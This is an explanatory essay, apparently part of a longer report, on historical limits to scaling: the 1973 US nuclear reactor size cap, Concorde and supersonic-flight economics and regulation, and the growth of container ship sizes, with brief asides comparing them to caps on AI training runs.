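On 5 March 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission announced that it would accept new plants for licensing review only up to about 1,300 MW. *Programatic Information for the Licensing of Standardized Nuclear Power Plants* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974) includes the press release and the staff study behind it, which puts the limit at 3,800 megawatts thermal (MWt). (A figure of 2,800 elsewhere in the same document is evidently a misprint.) That May, the rule became Regulatory Guide 1.49, *Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1973), which set 3,800 MWt as the most a utility should propose. A December revision (Atomic Energy Commission, 1973) extended the limit to every type of reactor and kept it in force until at least 1 January 1979.

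The Commission gave two main reasons. The first was lack of experience. New designs had grown from about 600 MW in 1965 to slightly above 1,300 MW in 1973, but the first plants in the 1,100 MW class were only starting up. The second was its staff's workload. Each increase in size brought design changes that the staff had to review, just as the number of applications was rising fast. Utilities had little reason to adopt a standard design while each new plant was larger than the last.

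The Commission's staff chose 3,800 MWt, the size the industry had already reached, and proposed to hold reactors there until operators had learned more. In its explanation, the Commission did not identify this size as a point beyond which reactors became dangerous. Makers of steam generating units had not paused in this way, with the poor results that Gordon described. The Commission also promised to give at least two years' notice before accepting applications for larger reactors, and to review carefully how the large plants had performed.

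The limit was formally weak, because every regulatory guide carried a notice that compliance was not required and that other solutions could be acceptable. But the Commission had announced that it would not review larger plants, and no utility could build a reactor without its permit. Manufacturers seem to have treated 3,800 MWt as a real ceiling. The Atomic Energy Commission listed the South Texas plant and Arizona's Palo Verde plant among the projects that would use standard designs, and the reactors at both began operating with licences for exactly 3,800 MWt.

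In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over as regulator, withdrew the guide that set the limit. Its *Regulatory Guide* (2007) explains that the industry had by then gained substantial experience with large plants. The commission's staff had already approved designs above 3,800 MWt and power increases at existing reactors. One of the commission's licence amendments allows Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania to run at 4,016 MWt. The EPR's design power is 4,590 MWt, according to *Maximum licensable core power rating*, an online engineering discussion.

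This is probably the closest precedent for an official cap on the size of a single AI training run. But experience outside the United States suggests that reactors would have stopped growing at roughly the same size without the American limit. The Soviet Union, France and West Germany were outside the Commission's authority, yet none of them built reactors much larger than 1,500 MW. The comparison is imperfect because French and German manufacturers had started from American designs.

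### Whether larger reactors were cheaper

The Commission and the manufacturers expected doubling a reactor's capacity to lower its cost per megawatt by about 25 percent, in line with the six-tenths rule. In 1981, the American energy analyst Charles Komanoff tested this against the costs of completed reactors. After allowing for safety rules that tightened over time, he found a saving of only 13 percent, as he recalled in an article for the Carbon Tax Center (2024). Larger reactors also took much longer to build and were harder to keep in service.

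Other economists got very different numbers, several of which Canterbery reviews in *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform*. Robin Cantor and James Hewlett estimated that doubling a plant's size cut its cost per unit of capacity by 47 percent, so a plant twice as large would cost only 6 percent more in total. William Mooz found savings from larger units in a first study but not in a follow-up with more data.

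Neither the 13 percent nor the 47 percent figure includes the full effect of construction time, so the gap between them matters less than it seems to. According to Canterbery, both studies found that longer construction largely offset the saving. The economist Martin Zimmerman found that cost rose in proportion to construction time. If so, a 13 percent saving disappears once the larger plant takes 15 percent longer to build (1/0.87 = 1.15), or about 14 extra months on an eight-year project. A 47 percent saving would disappear only if construction took 89 percent longer.

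The US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a study of American plants begun between 1966 and 1977, found that larger plants cost less per kilowatt than smaller ones that took equally long to build, but that in practice their longer construction times more than offset the saving. Cantor and Hewlett were two of the study's three main contributors, so it is not fully independent support.

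Delay caused only part of the extra cost. The Energy Information Administration treated construction time as a stand-in for things it could not measure directly, including design changes, safety equipment that regulators required partway through a project, and low labour productivity. In 1982 dollars, costs including interest rose from about $700 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. Three-quarters of the increase came from using more land, labour, materials and equipment, so faster licensing alone would not have prevented most of it.

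It is hard to say how much of that was due to safety. Management mattered too, since utilities that ran their own construction projects had lower costs. But a safety requirement that costs more per megawatt in a larger reactor acts like a higher B in the model of the cheapest generating unit, so it makes the best size smaller even if the rule doesn't mention size.

### The end of American orders

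The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, in which part of a core melted, had a much broader effect than the size limit. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* reports that costs and construction times rose steeply for plants under construction at the time. No new American plant began construction until 2009. Results still varied, and Florida's St. Lucie 2, one of the last reactors of that generation, took only six years to build.

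But the accident can't have started the collapse in orders, because American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. The slowdown in electricity demand that reduced orders for coal units also affected reactors, and What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power* cites high interest rates on construction in the same decade. High interest hurt nuclear plants more than their competitors because they took longer to build. In 1973 the Commission expected a nuclear plant to take 7.5 years and a comparable coal or oil unit about 6, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*. In Washington State, a public utility spent $2.1 billion on a reactor and stopped work when it was 60 percent complete. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put this example on the cover of its report on the industry.

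Komanoff thought that safety costs depended mainly on the number of reactors. If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, ten reactors would have one accident per thousand years on average, and a hundred would have one per century. To keep accidents equally rare as the industry grows tenfold, regulators must make each reactor ten times safer, even if a limit on unit size keeps reactors from getting any bigger.

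Safety therefore affected reactor building in three ways. The direct cap held a few designs at 3,800 MWt for a few years. The cost of making large cores safe reduced the advantage of size, and probably did more than the cap to keep reactors near 1,300–1,500 MW because it applied in every country that took the same precautions. After 1979, safety concerns helped keep American orders for reactors of any size at zero, though weak demand and expensive credit had already caused much of the decline by then.

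Efficiency improved in existing reactors but not in new ones. The average American reactor produced 55–60 percent of its maximum possible output in the years after Three Mile Island and has produced nearly 90 percent since about 2000, according to the Carbon Tax Center. The same reactor therefore produces roughly 50 percent more electricity. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Approved Power Uprates (1977-2021)* lists dozens of reactors that were also allowed to run at higher power. These improvements made old reactors more valuable, but a new one cost a utility much more to build than in the 1960s. American nuclear power is therefore not a case of growth stopping while the technology got cheaper. China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the world median since 1990, but independently verified costs from those countries are too scarce to provide a better test.

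### The case for small modular reactors

Some companies now propose to reverse the growth in unit size. Small modular reactors usually produce up to about 300 MW, and manufacturers hope to make most of their parts in factories. A smaller core has less decay heat and less radioactive material to release, so it may need fewer pumps and backup systems. Each project also costs less in total, which limits what a utility can lose if construction goes badly. The main objection is that small reactors lose economies of unit size.

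The two sides can be compared with a simple formula. Let S be the size of each reactor and N the number that a manufacturer has built. Suppose that cost per megawatt falls with size as S^(a−1), as in the earlier model, and falls with experience as N^(−l). For a fixed total capacity K, N equals K/S, so

cost per megawatt ∝ S^(a−1) × (K/S)^(−l) ∝ S^(a−1+l)

Small reactors are cheaper when l is greater than 1 − a, that is, when doubling the number built saves more than doubling the size would. The threshold is a saving of 13 percent by Komanoff's estimate and 25 percent by the manufacturers' old rule of thumb. The formula assumes that large and small reactors benefit equally from repetition, but small ones may benefit more because factory work is easier to repeat than work on a building site.

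In a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stewart (2022) modelled the costs of several reactor designs and found that small ones carried less financial risk but usually had no lower median cost. In bad cases, costs ran 10–11 percent above the median overrun for small reactors and 16–24 percent above it for large ones. A utility that could be ruined by one failed project might reasonably prefer a small reactor even if it was no cheaper.

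Even designers of small reactors have been drawn to larger sizes. The American company NuScale enlarged its reactor from 50 to 77 MW, and regulators approved the larger version in May 2025. Rolls-Royce's design, which the British government selected the following month, produces 470 MW, well above the usual limit for a small reactor.

In May 2025 Ontario approved construction of the first of four 300 MW reactors at Darlington, with a budget of C$20.9 billion for all four, or about C$17,400 per kilowatt. The first reactor accounts for C$6.1 billion and shared facilities for C$1.6 billion, which leaves an average of C$4.4 billion for each of the other three. The utility is counting on a saving of roughly 20 percent each time the number of reactors doubles. That would justify small units if Komanoff's 13 percent is right, but not if the old 25 percent rule is. These figures are only a budget,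 however, and American utilities in the 1960s and 1970s expected their reactors to cost far less than they did.

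## Airliner speed after Concorde

Airliners stopped getting faster, whereas coal units and reactors stopped getting bigger, so the flagship in this case is the fastest airliner in regular service. Cruising speeds rose for forty years and then fell back to about their 1958 level.

| Airliner | Year | Typical cruising speed |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 (propellers) | 1936 | about 200 mph |
| Lockheed Super Constellation (propellers) | 1951 | about 330 mph |
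| Boeing 707 (jet) | 1958 | 550–600 mph |
| Concorde (supersonic jet) | 1976 | about 1,350 mph (Mach 2) |
| Today's jets | 2026 | about 515–570 mph (Mach 0.78–0.86) |

Air France and British Airways flew 14 Concordes between them and retired the last in 2003. No supersonic airliner (one that flies faster than sound, about 660 mph in the cold air where jets cruise) has replaced them. Ordinary airliners kept getting cheaper to run throughout this period, so this case directly tests whether efficiency gains keep raising the top speed of airliners.

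### Wave drag and fuel

An aircraft disturbs the air around it, and the disturbances spread at the speed of sound. Below Mach 1 they travel ahead of the aircraft, so the air begins to move aside before the aircraft arrives. Above Mach 1 the aircraft outruns them and they pile up into shock waves, thin layers where the pressure jumps almost instantly. The engines must supply the energy in those shock waves, and engineers call the extra resistance wave drag. Wave drag begins a little below Mach 1, because air speeds up as it flows over the wing, and it is the main reason today's airliners cruise no faster than about Mach 0.86.

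The lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, compares the force that holds an aircraft up with the force that holds it back. At a ratio of 18, the engines need one tonne of thrust for every 18 tonnes of aircraft. Dietrich Küchemann, a German-born aerodynamicist whose work in Britain led to Concorde's wing, proposed an approximation for the best ratio that a good design could reach at Mach number M:

L/D = 4(M + 3)/M

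This gives 18.1 at Mach 0.85, 11.1 at Mach 1.7, 10 at Mach 2 and 8 at Mach 3. Most of the loss therefore occurs between ordinary jet speeds and moderate supersonic speeds.

The Breguet range equation turns this ratio into fuel. In level flight, lift equals the aircraft's weight W and thrust equals drag, so the thrust needed is W/(L/D). If the engines burn a weight c of fuel per hour for each unit of thrust, the aircraft loses weight at the rate

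dW/dt = −cW/(L/D)

It covers a distance V in that hour, where V is its speed. Dividing distance by weight lost and integrating from the starting weight W₀ to the final weight W₁ gives the range R:

R = (V/c) × (L/D) × ln(W₀/W₁)

The term V/c depends on how much of the fuel's energy the engines convert into useful push. For jet fuel it equals about 4,380 km multiplied by that efficiency, η. Rearranging the equation gives the share of the starting weight that the aircraft burns as fuel:

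fuel share = 1 − e^(−R/(4,380 × η × L/D))

The next table applies this to the 5,550 km between London and New York, comparing Concorde with a Boeing 747-400, a large subsonic jet from 1989. The assumed takeoff weights and seat counts are about 290 tonnes and 416 seats for the 747, and 185 tonnes and 100 seats for Concorde.

| Aircraft | Engine efficiency | L/D | Fuel share | Take-off weight per seat | Fuel per seat |
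|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 747-400, Küchemann's L/D | 36% | 18.1 | 18% | 0.70 t | 0.12 t |
| Concorde, Küchemann's L/D | 41% | 10 | 27% | 1.85 t | 0.49 t |
| Concorde, actual L/D | 41% | 7.1 | 35% | 1.85 t | 0.65 t |

Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio at Mach 2 was only about 7.1, well short of Küchemann's 10. Its designers were working in the 1960s and needed a wing that could also land on ordinary runways. But Concorde's engines at Mach 2 converted a larger share of their fuel's energy into useful work than the 747's did. Jet engines become more efficient at high speed, partly because the incoming air arrives already compressed.

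In service, Concorde burned about 13 kg of fuel per kilometre, or 0.73 tonnes per seat from London to New York. The 747-400 burned about 0.14 tonnes per seat. Both figures are slightly higher than the estimates, which leave out take-off and climb, but the ratio is almost the same, at roughly five to one. Aerodynamics explains only part of this difference. Concorde also weighed more than twice as much per seat, because it needed a strong, slender body and had to carry so much fuel. A hundred passengers and their luggage made up only about a twentieth of its take-off weight, so small losses in efficiency could use up the whole payload. Concorde also could not cross the Pacific without stopping.

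### What travellers bought

Concorde took about three and a half hours from London to New York, and an ordinary jet takes about seven. The faster flight is worth buying if a traveller values the time saved at more than the extra fare. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* puts the eventual price of a Concorde ticket at $20,000 in 2016 dollars. Boom is developing a supersonic airliner, Overture, so it has an interest in how people explain Concorde's failure, but this figure makes supersonic travel look expensive.

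The example below treats $20,000 as a return fare and compares it with invented fares of $1,000 in economy and $6,000 in business class. It assumes that Overture would fly New York–London in 3 hours 40 minutes, the time Funk (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Seeks To End 50-Year Ban on Supersonic Flights Over America*, and that tickets would sell at business-class fares, at which Boom hopes to make money.

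| Choice | Extra return fare | Hours saved | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde instead of economy | $19,000 | 7 | $2,700 |
| Concorde instead of business class | $14,000 | 7 | $2,000 |
| Overture instead of economy | $5,000 | 6.7 | $750 |
| Overture instead of business class | $0 | 6.7 | $0 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, $2,000 an hour is an income of $4 million. American government appraisals of transport projects have valued a business air traveller's time at around $60 an hour. That is an average, and an airline needs only enough passengers who value their time far more highly, but Concorde needed a hundred of them on every flight. The calculation also treats time on an ordinary flight as worthless. Someone who works or sleeps in business class loses less than seven hours, and so might pay less for a faster flight.

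Journey time is distance divided by speed, so a given increase in speed also saves less time when the aircraft is already fast. From London to New York, roughly 3,450 miles, going from 200 to 560 mph cuts the time in the air from 17.3 hours to 6.2. Going on to Concorde's 1,350 mph saves another 3.6 hours, and going from there to Mach 3 saves less than one. Faster aircraft don't shorten travel to the airport, security queues or baggage claim. The jets of 1958 had therefore already achieved most of the time savings possible from speed on this route, without incurring wave drag.

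### Where the efficiency gains went

New airliners in the mid-2010s burned roughly 45 percent less fuel per passenger-mile than those of the late 1960s. American fares per mile fell by 40 to 50 percent after inflation between the late 1970s and the 2010s, though some of that drop came from increased competition after deregulation in 1978. Airlines worldwide carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. Their total fuel use more than doubled over that period, so aviation as a whole looks much as Jevons would have expected, though rising incomes caused a good part of the growth.

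Some of the improvement went into range. Under the Breguet equation, a more efficient engine lets an aircraft fly the same distance on less fuel or farther on the same fuel. Early 707s sometimes had to stop for fuel when crossing the Atlantic westward, while Singapore Airlines now flies about 9,500 miles nonstop from Singapore to New York. Manufacturers also built larger aircraft, up to the Airbus A380, but they did not use the efficiency gains to increase speed.

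A small model suggests why. Suppose that the fare at speed V is f(V) and that a traveller values time at v per hour. The full cost of a trip of distance D is then

f(V) + vD/V

and the best speed is the one at which f′(V) = vD/V², where going slightly faster would add as much to the fare as it saved in time. If an efficiency gain takes the same amount off the fare at every speed, f′(V) stays the same and so does the best speed. This is the same result as for fuel costs in the model of generating units. The gain has to make *extra* speed cheaper before travellers will want more of it.

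The main improvement of the period, the high-bypass turbofan, probably made supersonic travel less competitive. It uses a wide fan to push a large mass of air around the engine core at moderate speed, which saves a great deal of fuel below Mach 1. At Mach 2 such a wide engine creates heavy drag, so designers of fast aircraft must use narrower, less economical fans. Subsonic fares fell but supersonic costs did not fall with them, which increased the extra fare a supersonic traveller would have to pay. Higher incomes since the 1970s have raised the value of time and should have made travellers more willing to pay for speed, but evidently not by enough to cover the difference.

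### The end of American funding and the 1973 ban

The shock waves that cause wave drag also reach the ground. On the way down they merge into two sudden jumps in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people below hear as a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. Unlike take-off noise, the boom follows the aircraft along its whole supersonic route.

American officials tested how many sonic booms the public would accept. In 1964 military jets produced about eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months, and by the end roughly a quarter of residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. At the time, the government was paying most of the development cost of the Boeing 2707, which was to carry about 300 passengers at close to Mach 3. Opponents cited the expense and the environment, Congress voted to end the funding in March 1971, and Boeing dropped the project.

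Two years later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special permission. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the proposal to replace this rule, explains that researchers in 1973 could not identify a boom level that people would accept, and that the technology to monitor and control booms was too limited. The agency therefore restricted speed as a stand-in for noise, but stated that speed itself was not its concern. In 1978 it extended the restriction to flights over the sea whose booms reached the American coast.

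The ban ruled out supersonic flight between New York and Los Angeles and on every other route across the country. In 1979–80 the American airline Braniff flew Concorde between Washington and Dallas at just under Mach 1. The flights saved passengers very little time, and Braniff ended them for lack of customers. Other countries also objected to sonic booms, and Malaysia's complaints interrupted British Airways' service to Singapore after only a few flights. That left mainly the North Atlantic, where Concorde could fly at Mach 2 for most of the way.

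### Whether the law or the cost ended supersonic travel

Boom calls Concorde a "gas guzzler" with unworkable economics and thinks the 2707 would have been worse, but it also argues that the ban on supersonic flight over land destroyed the case for any successor. Small business jets would have been the natural place to start, since their owners pay well to save time and a light aircraft is easier to make quiet. But business jets fly 75 percent of their miles over land, and according to Boom, manufacturers including Gulfstream and Dassault considered building supersonic ones and decided against it for that reason.

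Boom also suspects that the US government wanted to protect American manufacturers from Concorde, because a government worried about noise would have limited noise rather than speed. The FAA's explanation that nobody knew what noise limit to set seems at least as plausible. Officials had seen the public reaction to the tests, and the United States no longer had a supersonic airliner to promote.

The order of events favours cost over the ban on supersonic flight over land as the reason large airliners stayed subsonic. Pan American and TWA, whose orders Concorde's makers badly needed, gave up their options on 31 January 1973, before the ban that spring and the jump in oil prices that autumn. The timing isn't conclusive, because the FAA had proposed a ban in 1970 and the airlines could see one coming. Still, their best supersonic routes would have been over the Atlantic, where the ban didn't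 apply, and they turned the aircraft down anyway. The Pacific was also legally open, but Concorde lacked the range for it.

The Soviet Union provides a rough comparison, because the American rule against supersonic flight over land did not apply there. Its supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, flew over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata, but it carried passengers on only 55 scheduled flights, in 1977 and 1978, before the airline withdrew it. The Tu-144 was so unreliable and burned so much fuel that its failure doesn't prove much about a better aircraft, but it does show that permission to fly over land was not enough to make a supersonic airliner succeed.

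Fuel explains only a small part of the gap between Concorde and business-class fares. At an illustrative price of $1,000 a tonne, the fuel for a return trip would cost about $1,460 per Concorde seat and $280 per 747 seat. The difference of roughly $1,200 is less than a tenth of the $14,000 fare gap in the example. Most of the rest came from spreading the cost of maintenance, spare parts and training over only 14 aircraft, and from charging what rich customers would pay. British Airways raised its Concorde fares in the 1980s after finding that regular passengers already thought their tickets cost more than they did.

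The two explanations overlap, because a ban that removes half the routes leads to a smaller fleet, and a smaller fleet makes each seat more expensive. Even so, airlines could legally fly supersonic over the oceans for thirty years, with cheap fuel for much of that time, and no manufacturer thought it worth building a second supersonic airliner. High costs alone were probably enough to stop large supersonic airliners. The ban most clearly affected small business jets, and it may have kept the industry from gaining the experience that would have made a later airliner cheaper.

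### The proposal to replace the ban

On 6 June 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the FAA to repeal the ban on overland supersonic flight and set a noise standard instead. *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives the deadline for repeal as 3 December 2025. The agency missed that deadline, announced a proposal on 30 June 2026 and published it two days later.

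Under the proposal, a civil aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over land if its boom raised the pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, or about 18 times the limit. An operator would have to show the FAA, by measurement or modelling, that it could stay under the limit, and would then no longer need permission for each area or series of flights. The rule would regulate the harm directly instead of using speed as a proxy for it. Anyone writing rules for AI training also has to choose between regulating a harm and regulating a proxy.

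Airlines could meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold, so a shock wave heading down into the warmer air near the ground bends upward. If the aircraft is flying slowly enough, the wave turns back before it lands. In still air this happens as long as the aircraft moves no faster than the speed of sound at ground level. The speed of sound varies with the square root of absolute temperature, so in a standard atmosphere (288 kelvin at the ground and 217 at altitude) the highest quiet speed is

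M = √(288/217) ≈ 1.15

or about 760 mph. Wind and weather change this figure along the route, and the crew would need good forecasts to stay below it.

The time saved is modest. A 2,475-mile flight from New York to Los Angeles takes 4.4 hours in cruise at Mach 0.85 and 3.25 hours at 760 mph, so a passenger saves about 70 minutes each way. A passenger who valued an hour at $200 would pay roughly $470 more for the round trip. The aircraft would still experience wave drag, and it would carry the weight and narrow engines of a design meant to fly faster over the sea.

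The FAA based the figure of 0.11 on two sets of measurements. In one, NASA flew aircraft at Mach cutoff and recorded a low rumble on the ground, at about the level of background street noise. The other was a 1980 government study of faint Concorde booms that had bounced or bent through the upper atmosphere before reaching the ground in New England. The limit is the level at which Mach cutoff flight had worked. The agency had too little data to base it on what people will tolerate, and asked the public for evidence in favour of a different number. Beforehand, it had held eight listening sessions with manufacturers and trade associations, but none with people who live under flight paths.

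Public comments closed on 17 August 2026. The FAA promised a second proposal, on take-off and landing noise, by the end of the year, and set a target of mid-2027 for completing both rules (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming*, 2026). The 1973 ban remains in force until then. According to Greenberg Traurig, the House passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the FAA to lift the ban within a year, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July.

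Repealing the ban would partly test the legal explanation. If the ban kept supersonic aircraft away, manufacturers should begin selling them for overland routes after repeal. Little should change if the obstacle was cost. But the new rule would allow only the slowest and quietest supersonic flights, so weak sales could mean that the law was still too strict. Strong sales could be due to materials and engines, which are much better than in 1973. The FAA does not expect any manufacturer to apply for approval of a new aircraft until the take-off and landing standards exist.

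### What Boom's and NASA's aircraft have shown

Boom has tested Mach cutoff with the XB-1, a small demonstrator that carries only a pilot. The FAA cites the XB-1's flight of 10 February 2025, along with NASA's earlier tests, as evidence that an aircraft can exceed Mach 1 without an audible boom on the ground. An airline would have to do this every day, on a fixed schedule and in changing weather, which is much harder than doing it on a few flights in a test area. The XB-1 also provides no evidence on fares or fuel per seat, which would have to come from Overture, an airliner that has not yet flown.

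NASA is trying a different approach with the X-59, another single-seat aircraft. Its long, thin shape is meant to keep the separate shock waves from merging, so that people hear a soft thump even when it flies well above the Mach cutoff speed. The X-59 first flew in October 2025 and first exceeded Mach 1 on 5 June 2026 (Hatfield, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*, 2026). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the speed and altitude NASA plans to use over towns (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'*, 2026). By late October it had made more than 40 flights and reached Mach 1.53 (AIN, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*, 2026).

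These flights showed that the X-59 can reach the right speed and height, but not how loud it is. On 12 June, the boom from an F-15 fighter flying alongside drowned out whatever sound the X-59 produced (GeekRadar, *NASA now owns the X-59*, 2026). NASA took ownership of the X-59 from its builder, Lockheed Martin, on 18 November (D'Urso, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 QueSST After Acceptance Review*, 2026). The agency will next measure the sound over a test range in California, then fly the aircraft over several American communities and ask residents what they heard.

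Those surveys could give regulators a figure they lacked in 1973, the level of boom that people will accept. The FAA's proposal would prohibit even a soft thump above 0.11 pounds per square foot, so commercial flights at Mach 1.4 over land would probably need a further rule. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets global aviation standards, does not expect to finish its standard for low-boom aircraft until 2031.

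## Container ships, the Airbus A380 and the systems around them

The systems around a machine can limit its size, even when engineers know how to build a bigger one. Container ships need harbours, cranes and canals that fit them. Very large airliners need suitable airports and enough passengers who want the same flight.

Shipping companies measure a container ship's capacity in twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU). A standard 20-foot container counts as one TEU, and a 40-foot container counts as two. The largest ship carried about 5,500 TEU in 1995 and more than 23,000 in 2019, according to PortEconomics, a website run by academics who study ports. Since then the record has risen only slightly, to just over 24,300. The capacities in the table come from Port Economics, Management and Policy's *The Largest Available Containership, 1970-2024 (in TEUs)*, and most of the dimensions come from Merk's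 *Container Ship Size and Port Relocation*.

| Class | Year | Capacity (TEU) | Length | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regina | 1996 | 6,000 | about 320 m | about 40 m |
| Emma | 2006 | 12,500 | 397 m | 56 m |
| Triple E | 2013 | 18,000 | 400 m | 59 m |
| Megamax | 2019 | about 24,000 | 400 m | 61 m |

The capacities are approximate because they depend on the cargo. An Emma-class ship has room for about 15,200 empty containers but can carry only about 11,000 that weigh 14 tonnes each.

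The largest container ships have hardly grown longer since 2006. Designers added capacity by making ships wider, stacking containers higher and using the space inside the hull better. *The Impact of Mega-Ships*, a 2015 study by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, estimated that a 400-metre ship could hold about 22,000 TEU and cited designs for 24,000 TEU ships that were 430 to 456 metres long. Shipyards have since built 400-metre ships that hold 24,000 TEU.

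### The saving at sea

Larger ships use less fuel per container because water resistance depends mostly on the surface of the hull and, as with boilers, surface grows more slowly than volume. Naval architects approximate the engine power a ship needs with the admiralty formula,

P = Δ^(2/3) × v³ / C

where P is power, Δ is the weight of the loaded ship, v is its speed and C is roughly constant for similar hulls. Power per tonne therefore varies as v³/Δ^(1/3). At a given speed, a ship twice as heavy needs about 21 percent less power per tonne.

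Malchow (2017), in *Growth in containership sizes to be stopped?*, used the formula to separate the effects of size and speed in two generations of ships owned by the Danish company Maersk. The Triple E has 3.25 kilowatts of engine power per TEU, 40 percent less than the Emma class. It weighs 24 percent more when loaded, which accounts for a saving of only 7 percent (1.24^(−1/3) = 0.93). Its top speed is 23 knots instead of 26, which by itself would save about 31 percent. Better engines and hulls presumably account for the rest.

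Other savings from size have also shrunk. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 TEU cuts the empty ship's weight per TEU, a rough guide to construction cost, by 15 percent, while going from 14,000 to 18,000 cuts it by only 5 percent. If a crew costs $1.5 million a year whatever the ship's size, the first increase saves about $190 a year per TEU of capacity and the second about $24.

The International Transport Forum compared the total cost per container of ships of about 8,500, 15,000 and 19,000 TEU. It found that, excluding savings from designing ships for lower speeds, the increase from 15,000 to 19,000 TEU saved only a quarter to a sixth as much as the increase from 8,500 to 15,000. Those design changes accounted for at least 55 to 63 percent of what the newest ships saved.

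Some later estimates are more favourable to larger ships. The shipping association BIMCO calculated that the largest ships cost 25 percent less per TEU to build and fuel than ships of 10,500 TEU, according to Maritime Professional's *Ships Above 12,000 TEU Drive 100% Increase in Average Ship Size* (2024). A study that PortEconomics summarised in 2019 found that a 25,000 TEU ship would still be cheaper per container than a 20,000 TEU one, unless freight rates were very low or the ship sailed too empty. Larger ships therefore probably still saved money at sea, but the saving had become small enough for other costs to cancel it.

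### The costs in port

A wider ship needs cranes with a longer reach. At the end of 2014, 31 terminals in northern Europe handled very large container ships, but only 16 had cranes that could reach across an 18,000 TEU ship. The others had to use workarounds, such as turning the ship around at the quay to unload the far side. Heavier ships also pull harder on their moorings, so many quays need stronger walls.

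Larger container ships need deeper channels and higher bridges. In 2015 the largest ships could not reach Hamburg fully loaded, because they needed 16 metres of water and the River Elbe allowed only 14.8 metres even at high tide. The port authority of New York and New Jersey began a $1 billion project to raise the Bayonne Bridge, which had kept out ships above about 7,000 TEU. The International Transport Forum estimated that very large ships cost the rest of the transport system about an extra $0.4 billion a year, but called the figure rough and tentative.

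Large ships also concentrate a port's work into fewer, busier days. Merk reports that the number of weekly services between Asia and Europe fell from 38 in 2013 to 33 in 2016. A terminal needs enough cranes, storage space and workers for its busiest day, so some of them stand idle until the next large ship arrives.

Unloading does not speed up in proportion to ship size. Cranes are wider than the stacks they serve, so two cannot work on neighbouring stacks at once. They also carry each container farther across a wide ship. Malchow estimated that a 19,000 TEU ship spends 2.9 days in port per call, compared with 1.7 days for a 7,000 TEU one.

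Delays in port also increase fuel use. Suppose a ship sails 21,000 nautical miles on a round trip at 16 knots, which takes 55 days, and spends another 21 days in port. The International Transport Forum found that very large ships stay in port about 20 percent longer than others, which would add 4.2 days here. To keep to the same schedule, the ship must sail at 17.3 knots. Engine power rises with the cube of speed, but the voyage takes less time, so fuel use rises with the square of speed, or by about 17 percent.

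### A worked example

A ship that sails part empty spreads its costs over fewer containers. Malchow reproduces estimates by DNV GL, a company that certifies ships, that put the cost per container at 100 for a full 14,000 TEU ship and 89 for a full 21,000 TEU ship. The larger ship's cost per container rises to 98 when it is 90 percent full and 103 when it is 85 percent full, so it loses its advantage over a full 14,000 TEU ship when about an eighth of its space is empty.

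The example below sets DNV GL's base figure of 100 at an invented $200 per TEU. It also assumes that a crane costs $800 an hour, moves 1.6 TEU per lift and handles each container once at each end of the voyage. Cranes make 25 lifts an hour on the smaller ship and 20 on the larger one. Malchow used this contrast for ships that differed more in size.

| Cost per TEU carried | 14,000 TEU ship, 90% full | 21,000 TEU ship, 90% full | 21,000 TEU ship, 85% full |
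|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | $220 | $196 | $206 |
| Cranes at both ends | $40 | $50 | $50 |
| Total | $260 | $246 | $256 |

When both ships are 90 percent full, the larger one saves $24 per TEU in ship costs but adds $10 in crane costs, so the shipping company is $14 better off. If dredging, stronger quays and extra storage cost more than $14 per TEU, the larger ship raises the total cost of transport. If the larger ship is only 85 percent full, that threshold falls to $4. This is the same trade-off as in the model of the cheapest generating unit, with port costs in place of breakdowns.

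A utility bore the cost of its own breakdowns, but shipping companies leave much of the cost of the dredging and construction that larger ships require to port authorities, which often use public money. Malchow argued that this left shipping companies, ports and their customers all worse off, and proposed that northern European ports agree on a maximum ship size. Merk notes that ports in the same region rarely act together to refuse larger ships, because each fears losing traffic to the others.

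High public costs therefore do little to deter shipowners directly. Owners do suffer when a ship cannot enter enough ports, waits too long at the quay or sails too empty, and these problems more likely explain why they stopped ordering larger ships. Oil tankers set a precedent in the 1970s, when the largest could carry more than 500,000 tonnes but few ports could receive them. Today's largest tankers carry about 440,000 tonnes.

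### The Strait of Malacca

Most ships from East Asia to Europe pass through the Strait of Malacca, which lies between Malaysia and Indonesia and is about 21 metres deep. A well-known 1999 study treated this depth as the natural limit on container ship growth and estimated that the largest possible ship, the "Malaccamax", would carry 18,000 TEU.

Ships passed that capacity in 2014 without coming near the depth limit, because they had become wider and taller rather than much deeper. Designs for 24,000 TEU ships needed only about 16 metres of water. Malchow put the limit at about 30,000 TEU, where he expected a ship to need 20 metres of water. Port Economics, Management and Policy puts the limit much lower and expects growth to level off near 25,000 TEU, close to what the strait allows. The depths of actual ships fit Malchow's figure better. A ship too deep for Malacca could also take a longer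 route through Indonesia's Lombok Strait.

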